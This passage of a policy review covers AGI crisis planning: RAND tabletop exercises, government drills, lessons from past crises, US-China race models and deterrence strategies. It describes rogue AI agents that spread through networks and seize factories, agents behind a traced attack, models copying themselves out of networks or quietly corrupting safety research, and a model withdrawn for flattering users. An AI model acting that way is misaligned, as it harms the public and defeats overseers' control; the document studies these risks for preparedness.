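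Each exercise simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the part of the US National Security Council in which the heads of departments agree on advice for the President. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation, take the other seats. For two hours they respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, which usually gets worse halfway through. Notetakers record which judgements the players struggle with and what they wish they had. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) justify the format by arguing that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want to know what people would try to do in one.

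The Two Moonshots scenario begins with an intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the wider series of exercises has drawn policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, and that even experienced policymakers struggled with this scenario.

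Players often wanted to remove obstacles facing American developers. They proposed capital investment and looser energy regulations, and looked for ways to give developers sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China. Players who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder the Chinese programme, while those who mainly feared the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power for whoever reaches a capability first, wanted a more aggressive response, faster than normal government procedures allow.

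None of the players could check the assumption in the Chinese timetable that AGI was a year away, or the company's claim that it already existed. They wanted a quick way to test such claims and to judge whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Even their estimates of how much time they had varied with how each of them defined AGI.

The order of events may also have influenced the answers. The company's request came after the news from China, when players were already thinking about a race. If the request had come first, players might have asked more about whether the company's system was safe.

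Robot Insurgency, the game covered in the companion report, starts with a cyberattack that nobody can trace. The attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

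RAND ran this scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players. Only 17 were current or former US government officials, some of whom had held very senior posts, and 11 of the 17 played in the last run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, so the results mostly show how well-informed analysts reason about such a crisis.

In the first turn, the players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its help, so players in every run wanted a faster way to identify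 the attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating suspect data centres.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that this difficulty is realistic. OpenAI took nine days to trace the break-in to its own agents, two days longer than the game allows.

In the second turn, players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines and strike back at the agents, but doubted the government could do either well. Their proposed counterattacks ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They had no list of the machines most at risk and no estimate of what a shutdown would do to the economy. In two runs they argued over what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy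 dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that everyone's plans relied on.

RAND's later games revealed similar gaps in other fields. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants could not agree whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak. In the seven games described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*,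 players faced a Chinese campaign that combined propaganda, hacking and physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, and noted that state and local officials might encounter the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

### Exercises that governments joined or ran

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research organisation. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. According to *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, participants considered how AI might develop by 2030 depending on how fast capabilities grew, how well people could control the systems, and how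 many developers were at the frontier.

The five resulting scenarios are a stall at the present level, an advanced but mostly controllable AI that leaves society vulnerable, a contest between several controllable superintelligences, a single controllable superintelligence, and a superintelligence that nobody controls. The fourth shows why the workshop was useful, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota associate it with a risk of global tyranny, while a government that worries only about losing control might count it as a success.

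The workshop report mainly recommends that governments start preparing now for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. It also relays more demanding proposals from the workshop, including limits on AI in key military decisions and a ban on developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Canada has not adopted these as policy, and the report does not necessarily represent every participant's view. The organisers chose the scenarios to highlight neglected risks, so the list does not indicate how likely each one is.

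Senior European officials have rehearsed a situation closer to an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members in each. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had public funding and backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

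The officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product, and damaging an industry it wanted to build. They also did not know which essential services were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. These results are stronger evidence about officials than those of Robot Insurgency because the participants were officials, though they were still playing the roles of their own ministers.

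The US Army's exercise of 27 April 2026 had a narrower purpose. It brought 14 cybersecurity executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for half a day. In the scenario, an enemy in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. According to the Army's own account, carried in EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, participants had to identify existing tools that would help, and the Army intended to try promising ones within 30 to 90 days. The planned follow-up was quick, but it concerned what to buy, and the exercise did not require anyone to decide who may switch off a model.

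Members and staff of two House of Representatives committees have also simulated a 2027 Taiwan crisis that included suspected Chinese cyberattacks on American ports, freight railways and airports. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that participants grappled with which networks to defend first, how to work with private operators and how far the conflict might escalate. As in the Army's exercise, the enemy was a state using AI as a weapon. A loss of control over AI would have raised different questions, and participants would first have had to ask whether there was an enemy.

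### What a two-hour game can show

Games are good at revealing that something is missing. If a dozen players want a list of vulnerable power stations and nobody knows where to find one, a single run exposes the problem, even if the players don't resemble the real cabinet. The same goes for unclear authority, since the European officials, however talented or well-meaning, could not have settled questions their governments had never decided.

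Games can also reveal first reactions that officials might want to question in advance. In Robot Insurgency, players turned to large shutdowns before they knew how much harm those shutdowns would cause. Planners could estimate that harm now, without the pressure of an emergency.

Exercises cannot show how likely any of this is, because their designers decide what happens. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. Agreement among players is also weaker evidence than it looks. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. But even if only 47 per cent of such meetings would reach that view, four out of four would do so by chance about one time in 20. The runs were also not independent, since the same organisation wrote the scenario, chose the players and interpreted the notes. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On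 Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* pools 26 games, which reduces the role of chance, but those games also share a common origin.

Games are also weak evidence of how real leaders would behave. A player who recommends confronting China doesn't have to live with the consequences. A president would have to think about markets, voters and soldiers, might distrust the advisers, and could face the decision after several nights without sleep. The Principals Committee only advises, so even a perfect simulation of it would leave out the president, who makes the decision.

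Players can also ask for new capabilities without paying for them. Smith and colleagues plan a useful check, in which they may let future groups trace the attack quickly to see whether that helps. If a group that knows who attacked still cannot agree on a response, the money for faster tracing might do more good elsewhere.

### Why a good exercise can leave a country unprepared

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an influenza pandemic that starts in China. Nineteen federal departments and agencies and 12 states took part, along with hospitals and local health departments. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. The department's draft report, dated October 2019, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. It also found that the department lacked clear authority and enough money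 to lead, and that American factories could not make enough protective equipment.

The first confirmed American case of Covid-19 came about three months after the exercise. Hospitals ran short of masks, and in March 2020 the White House moved the lead from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The exercise can't fairly be blamed for the mask shortage, because three months was too short to build an industry. But officials could have agreed on who was in charge in that time, at little expense. The exercise had correctly identified the problem, but that was not enough to get it fixed.

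The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It focused on coping with widespread illness and included too little on preventing the spread. Exercise Cygnus tested the influenza plans in 2016, but most of its recommendations were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise that year, involved a coronavirus and raised the need for quarantine and contact tracing, but it did not lead to a national system. *Insights from the UK COVID-19 Inquiry on Pandemic Lessons* (Posta, 2026) summarises a discussion in which participants also thought that the virus was new but the failures it exposed were long established.

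AI planners could repeat this mistake. Robot Insurgency and the European, Army and congressional exercises all centre on cyberattacks. A government that prepared only for those might be slow to recognise a model that was quietly corrupting its developer's safety research, because no power station would fail and no hospital would report an emergency. One remedy is to prepare resources useful in many crises, such as technical staff, reliable communications and a known person in charge. But this has limits. Britain had general emergency committees in 2020, but it also needed mass contact tracing, which it could have designed only with a disease like Covid-19 in mind.

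The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six. Organisers of AI exercises do not have to meet a similar timetable. The report on Canada's March 2025 workshop came out in 2026, at least nine months later. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow almost fivefold in nine months.

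An exercise is more likely to lead to change if a particular organisation has to produce something afterwards. In June 2024 CISA held the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that the results were to feed into a guide to working together on such incidents. CISA published the guide in January 2025, slightly late.

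Publishing a guide does not by itself make a government ready. Eighteen months after that guide, Hugging Face and OpenAI held separate parts of the evidence about one attack, and no government office combined them in time. As far as the public record shows, that attack did more than any exercise to prompt the federal incident-reporting channels that followed in October 2026. Officials who had rehearsed a similar crisis may have set up the channels faster, but nobody has tested this.

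### The financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19

Real emergencies provide evidence that exercises can't, because the decisions had consequences. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), compares three emergencies and concludes that crises lead to lasting international rules mostly where suitable institutions already exist. Crises speed up the use of such institutions, but "rarely create them from scratch".

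| Crisis | Already in place | What changed during the crisis or afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum | Emergency lending and bailouts, a larger role for the G20, a Financial Stability Board in place of the Forum, and stricter rules on bank capital |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, and informal contacts between experts | A more centralised British response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance |
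| COVID-19, from 2020 | A World Health Organization (WHO) that could not enforce its advice | National responses that differed widely, and later a pandemic agreement with few binding commitments |

People did build new connections during these crises. For example, security experts shared information about WannaCry quickly and informally. But they relied on existing relationships and on a centre the British government had opened a few months earlier.

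Of the three responses, the one to the financial crisis offers the most hope that an AI disaster would bring governments together. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute it to four things: all the major economies suffered at once, officials understood how the damage spread, institutions were ready, and a few people had the authority to act fast. The reforms also included a working trigger. Regulators score the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

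When credit froze, however, central banks could create money and lend it, and they had long-standing legal powers over the banks. No public body can do anything comparable for a dangerous model, and most governments have no authority over its developer. Bankers and regulators also had more time. Signs of serious trouble appeared in August 2007, 13 months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and central banks dealt with several smaller failures in between. Wilkinson and colleagues perhaps overstate how well officials understood events, since for much of that period officials did not know which banks held the bad loans. They had nonetheless studied bank runs for generations, whereas no AI model has escaped on that scale for anyone to study.

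WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries in a single day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service (NHS) £92 million. The program exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March, but many organisations had not installed the fix. Some NHS trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. That evening an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address that turned out to work as an off switch.

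An AI agent would be harder to stop in this way. WannaCry was a fixed program that did the same thing on every machine, so one discovery worked against all the copies, whereas an agent might change its method once defenders blocked it. Defenders could also stop WannaCry without knowing who had released it, but the players in Robot Insurgency thought that almost everything depended on knowing who was responsible. The lesson about installing fixes promptly still applies, because an AI attacker would also look for known flaws first.

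Chatham House uses COVID-19 as a cautionary example. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. Despite the shared danger, governments blamed each other for the outbreak, competed for vaccines and followed very different policies, while low public trust made emergency measures harder to enforce. The death rate fell sharply only after mass vaccination, which quickly created programmes such as Operation Warp Speed in the United States helped make possible.

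AI could be harder to contain than a virus in some ways and easier in others. A virus does not plan, and doctors could test for it and count the cases, whereas a capable model might evade detection. New Zealand kept the disease out for a long time by closing its border, but a closed border would not stop a model that people reach over the internet. However, every copy of a model needs a computer, which somebody can switch off. The dispute over the virus's origins does have a parallel in AI. After an AI disaster, the best evidence would belong to a developer that might be liable for the damage, and rival countries would be quick to accuse the developer's country.

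Three cases cannot show which of the proposed conditions matters most, especially because the financial crisis met all four and COVID-19 met hardly any. Chatham House also counts a response as a success if it left lasting institutions behind, which is not the same as limiting the harm. Poorer countries had little say in the financial rules made in 2008 and afterwards, although the crisis hurt them too. Countries without frontier developers could be in the same position after an AI crisis.

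Even so, the practical advice is sound because it would take few resources to follow. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements before there is any prospect of signing them. American officials did this with a plan to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of powerful greenhouse gases, years before other countries accepted the idea in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have formal duties in a crisis, so that a body like UK AISI would not have to negotiate its role during the emergency.

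Even if an agreement were drafted in advance, governments would still have to be willing to sign it. Bank failures in 2008 hurt the United States, Europe and China at the same time, and none of them could gain much from the others' losses. But an AI crisis might cripple one country's networks and leave another's intact, or it might involve a model that one government feared and another hoped to own.

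## How does rivalry between the United States and China change what each can prepare?

The United States and China both fear what a powerful AI model could do to them, and both would like to have one first. Their fear gives them reason to test slowly, share warnings and keep the option of stopping, but wanting to be first gives them reason to hurry and disclose as little as possible. Each government has to prepare for both the technology and the other government, and a measure that helps with one can make the other harder to deal with.

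### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who wrote the standard account in 1978, traced much of the problem to uncertainty. A state that cannot tell whether its rival's new weapon is for attack or defence tends to assume the worst. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, applies this idea to AI. Sarah Kreps points out that the superpowers could count each other's missiles, whereas progress in AI is mostly hidden in data, private code and computing clusters.

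Some preparations for an AI emergency could look to a rival like an attempt to win the AI race. Suppose the US government built a hardened data centre under a military base so that it could keep testing models during a cyberattack. Chinese analysts might take it for the start of a secret AGI project in a place that China could no longer attack. A plan to take over private computing power in a crisis would look much the same to them. Rivalry does the least harm to preparations that would be useless in a race. Plans to shut down an escaped model or to run hospitals without a network, for example, should worry nobody.

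### What rivalry makes harder

Haste is the easiest effect of rivalry to document. Brundage, who once advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, looked at the reports that companies publish with new models. In 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks with a model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but companies were also releasing models with faults they could have found beforehand, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. This evidence is about competition between companies, most of them American, so the haste would not disappear if China stopped competing.

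AI companies' safety policies reflect a fear of holding back while rivals do not. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Governments have reason to share this fear. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then broke it on a large scale, which showed that a country that gives something up cannot be sure its rival has done the same.

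Secrecy has drawbacks even among allies. For part of 2026, the US government kept foreign testing bodies away from American models. This may have reduced the risk of leaks, but it also left the government without a second opinion from UK AISI.

Rivals also distrust each other's warnings. In April 1941 Winston Churchill warned Stalin that German forces were moving towards the Soviet border. Stalin suspected that Britain wanted to draw him into the war, and he was unprepared when Germany invaded in June. Chinese officials would be similarly suspicious if the United States warned them that a Chinese model was about to escape, because slowing the Chinese developer would suit the United States whether or not the warning was true.

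### What rivalry helps to pay for

Rivalry can also prompt a government to act quickly. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States had created NASA and the research agency now called DARPA. It had also begun to fund more science and language teaching, which arguments about the long-term value of education would probably not have achieved as quickly.

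Rivalry has begun to draw attention to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that a commission advising Congress on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it. Rivalry has also built expertise. In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which fitted the priorities of an administration sceptical of AI regulation. Its staff can use the same methods on American models.

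Government spending has mostly gone to capability. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the incoming US president, cites estimates that China's government had pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s, at least double what the US federal government had committed. The memo came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Chips help a government run its own tests in a crisis, but neither government funded them for that purpose.

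Security may be where the interests of racing and safety overlap most. Brundage cites RAND research that found frontier companies are years away from reliably stopping a capable state from stealing their models. The risk of theft is a reason to limit who can access a model's weights and how quickly large files can leave the network. Both limits would also make it harder for a model to copy itself outside the network.

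### A game of racing and preparing

A simple game shows when rivals can be careful without losing too much to each other. Each country either prepares carefully or races, without knowing what the other has chosen. Each number is an invented score for the country choosing between the rows, and higher is better.

| | Rival prepares | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare carefully | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

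Let *q* be the chance that the rival prepares. Preparing is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Preparing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Both countries would rather prepare together than race together, but a country that thinks its rival is only 60 per cent likely to prepare does better on average by racing.

Now suppose the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*q*, which is more than 4*q* for every value of *q*. Each country races even if it is certain that the other will be careful, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is enough for both countries to be careful in the earlier version, which is a coordination game, but here somebody has to change the payoffs.

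*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models when two rival countries are driven to race and when both could develop AGI carefully. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either sacrifices safety for speed, both lose *c* because the danger is shared. Two countries going at the same pace each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, but a careful country facing a faster rival has a lower chance, *x*. Speeding up alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. If this gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, careful development by both is stable, but so is a race. For example, if *A* − *B* is 8 and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, the gain is 2. The race would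 go ahead if *c* were 1, but if *c* were 3, each country would have a reason to hold back as long as the other did.

The version of the model with repeated decisions matters more for a sudden arrival. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Suppose that the gain from racing exceeds the shared danger by 1, and that staying careful earns 0.1 more per round than racing alone. Both countries then stay careful if AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 10 per cent. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as both sides come to think AGI is near, which is when accidents would matter most.

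*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, uses a model that includes sabotage and reaches more pessimistic conclusions. Cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all worsen the prospects for cooperation. Conditions for cooperation can appear only once Root adds the accumulating dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and even then the cooperation he describes is about preventing others from obtaining AI. Repeated play helps under some conditions in the other RAND model but does harm in Root's, so neither model gives a government good reason to expect that a long rivalry will lead the two countries to show restraint.

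### Knowing how far the rival has got

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more information often makes an AI race more dangerous. In its model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

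The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | no risk | 33% risk of disaster | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the upper row, skill counts for more than risk-taking. Teams that know neither side's capability take every precaution, because the danger added by cutting corners outweighs the likely gain. Once both capabilities are public, a leader with a close competitor cuts corners to stay in front. A leader that is far ahead has less need to, but close races are common enough to raise the average risk. The exception is in the lower row, where public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when the teams are less hostile and risk-taking counts for more than skill, though complete ignorance is still safest.

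Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, and merging teams usually does too. With no information, enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

These results concern knowledge of a rival's capability, whereas in the game of racing and preparing each country needed to know how its rival would behave. A government might therefore gain from showing how carefully its developers work while hiding how far they have progressed. This would be hard in practice, because an inspector who can confirm that a company tested its best model will probably learn how good the model is. The model used by Armstrong and colleagues also leaves out war, and ignorance of a rival's capability would look less safe if it could lead to an attack.

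### Reaching AGI first

The most ambitious strategy is to win the race to AGI. Its advocates believe that somebody will build AGI and that whoever does will set the terms for everyone else, so a democracy should build it first. A country with a comfortable lead could also give up some of it to work on safety, a delay that a country level with its rival might not risk.

SCSP wants several state-backed "moonshots" in parallel. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, led by a general and modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. A steering committee of scientists would report to the President for six months, as a similar body did in 1940, and a national infrastructure bank would provide longer-term loans. The National Security Council would plan how to disrupt or destroy AGI systems that an enemy had turned into weapons.

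A state-run project would close some of the gaps in American readiness. Officials would have the logs and the engineers, and could stop a run without first finding the legal authority to do so. But the government would need a lot of warning to carry out such a project. The Manhattan Project took about three years from the Army's takeover in 1942 to the first test. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might move faster by using the Defense Production Act to claim the computing power that private developers need, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. Even then, vetting staff and securing sites would take months.

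The main objection is that the project could start the race it was meant to win. A Chinese leader who had hoped to follow American companies cheaply would have to reconsider after learning that the US government was building AGI under a general. Supporters can answer that China is already competing and that American hesitation would not slow it down. That answer depends on a disputed reading of China's plans, and even if it is right, it does not address the danger from the project's own model.

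Hastings-Woodhouse describes what would make a state project safer, without taking a position on whether one is wise. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could refuse permission for a new training run. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and someone would argue on behalf of anonymous objectors. The project would test its models whenever effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set factor. In 2025 that factor was 2 in OpenAI's policy, 4 in Anthropic's and 6 in Google DeepMind's, so a 64-fold increase would prompt six checks at OpenAI and only two at Google DeepMind. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay in sending that intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one.

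The hardest requirement is to keep the option of stopping. If a project existed only to beat China, its director, budget and deadline would all depend on continuing. The board would need its own intelligence on Chinese progress to check any claim by the director that stopping meant defeat.

### Deterring or sabotaging a rival's bid

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no superpower would let a rival get that far. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid for sole dominance, the others would covertly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, physically attack its data centres. If both countries expect this,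 neither has much reason to try. In the game above, the threat reduces the reward for racing alone.

MAIM is attractive because it needs no trust or treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they believed their survival was at stake. If so, governments would do better to prepare for such threats and stabilize them than to improvise them in a panic.

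Critics have found several weak points in this form of deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford observes that a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line, but a bid for superintelligence does not. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that deterrence assumes a stage of progress that outsiders can see and interrupt before it is too late. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat is credible at all, because he thinks neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

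Timing a strike looks like the most serious problem, because the decisive work might be AI research done by AI inside one company. OpenAI needed nine days to trace a large attack to its own agents, even though it had all the logs, and a foreign spy agency would know far less. The effects of even a successful strike may not last. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and better hidden programme. An AI developer could do the same more easily if copies of its model survived elsewhere.

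Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence does not require certainty. A government that thinks its trillion-dollar project has a one-in-three chance of ending in sabotage may prefer a slower course. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the uncertainty easier to judge by splitting the prediction into three steps. China would have to expect that an American superintelligence would disempower it, China would have to act to prevent that, and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war. If each step had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about 34 per cent. The paper also separates the claim that states already deter each other in this way from the claim that people should try to bring such deterrence about, so someone could reject the prediction and still prefer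 a world in which both countries advanced slowly under mutual threat.

A government following this strategy would need spies inside foreign developers, cyber forces with access prepared in advance, and a reliable line to the rival's leaders so that they did not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Gaining such access can take months or years, but the order to carry out the sabotage might have to come within days of an ambiguous report, when most reports could be false alarms. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American officials rehearse this decision, including the timing and means of any move against a Chinese AGI programme. The exercise would be more useful if it included a round in which the intelligence proved wrong.

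### Withstanding the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. The strategy borrows from the Cold War, when the superpowers became less nervous once each had forces that could survive a first strike. It aims to avoid disaster whatever path AI takes, while keeping as many options open as possible.

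Resilience is useful whenever AGI arrives and whether or not China is racing, which is a large advantage for a government that does not know which forecast to believe. In the game, resilience raises the result for a country that prepares while its rival races. If that result rises from 0 to 1, preparing becomes worth 1 + 3*q*, and it is the better choice when the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to prepare, down from two-thirds. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive strategy, since a country has to last through several different AI races and cannot win them with one sprint.

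Whether other states could get through the transition safely depends on what a state that leads in AI could do to them. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that nuclear weapons would still protect a state that was far behind. To disarm it, an attacker would have to find and destroy all its nuclear weapons at once, despite decoys, random movements and isolated communications, using a plan that nobody could test in real conditions. For example, an attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all.

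Fearon worries more about AI that helps small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or turn a society against itself. Nuclear submarines do not defend against these threats, and hardening a data centre does not help control the model inside it. Frelinger and Mueller could fairly answer that their strategy does not stop a government from adding biological defences or rules for developers. But any protection against loss of control would then come from the rules rather than the strategy.

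The work would fall to energy regulators, cyber agencies, military planners and the companies. New power lines and weapons take years, while spare equipment and better network defences can take weeks or months. Even a late start does some good, unlike a half-negotiated treaty or a half-built state project.

### Restraining the race

Restraint is easiest to justify if an uncontrolled AI would hurt both countries, whichever one built it. The winner would then gain nothing from losing control, and *c* in the RAND model would outweigh the gain from coming first. Brundage sees three interests the United States and China might share. Neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. Both would prefer that terrorists and smaller states be unable to steal the best models, and both have reason to stop widely available AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

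The obvious objection to an agreement to slow down is that one country could cheat by continuing in secret, leaving the other with the worst result in the game. Brundage answers that advanced AI still needs large numbers of specialised chips and data centres that outsiders can see, so governments could check at least part of what a rival was doing. He admits that they could know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for.

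Restraint would need inspectors, negotiators and agreed standards, and treaties usually take years. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. A short pause could begin much sooner than a full agreement if its terms were drafted in advance.

A leader can also slow down alone, within limits. A developer eight months ahead could spend three months on safety work and keep a lead of about five months, provided that its rival did not speed up or steal the model. Advocates of winning and advocates of restraint both want a secure lead and a leader willing to use part of it for safety work. They disagree about what to do if the lead runs out before that work is finished.

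### Would an early lead last?

All four strategies depend on how long a first-mover advantage would last. The best argument that it could last is that an intelligence explosion might let even a short lead grow before anyone caught up. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests testing strategies against this possibility, as well as against whether breakthroughs are easy to copy and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

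CNAS doubts that a technical lead would turn into power by itself. A state would have to apply AGI to valuable tasks, and the AGI would have to do them at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives, either of which could fail to happen. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China develops it first, which makes sense only if a follower would have time to do so.

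The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested its own bomb. The monopoly did not give the United States control of Soviet policy. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because an atomic bomb cannot help design a better bomb, as an AI system might help design a better AI. But it does show that a monopoly is of limited use to a government unwilling to do what is needed to keep it.

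In exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, belief in a lasting advantage made players more aggressive, so the belief could cause trouble even if the advantage turned out to be brief. Rideout co-author Karl Mueller thinks real leaders might attack because they expect a decisive weapon, even if it would never have worked.

### Is China racing, and how far behind is it?

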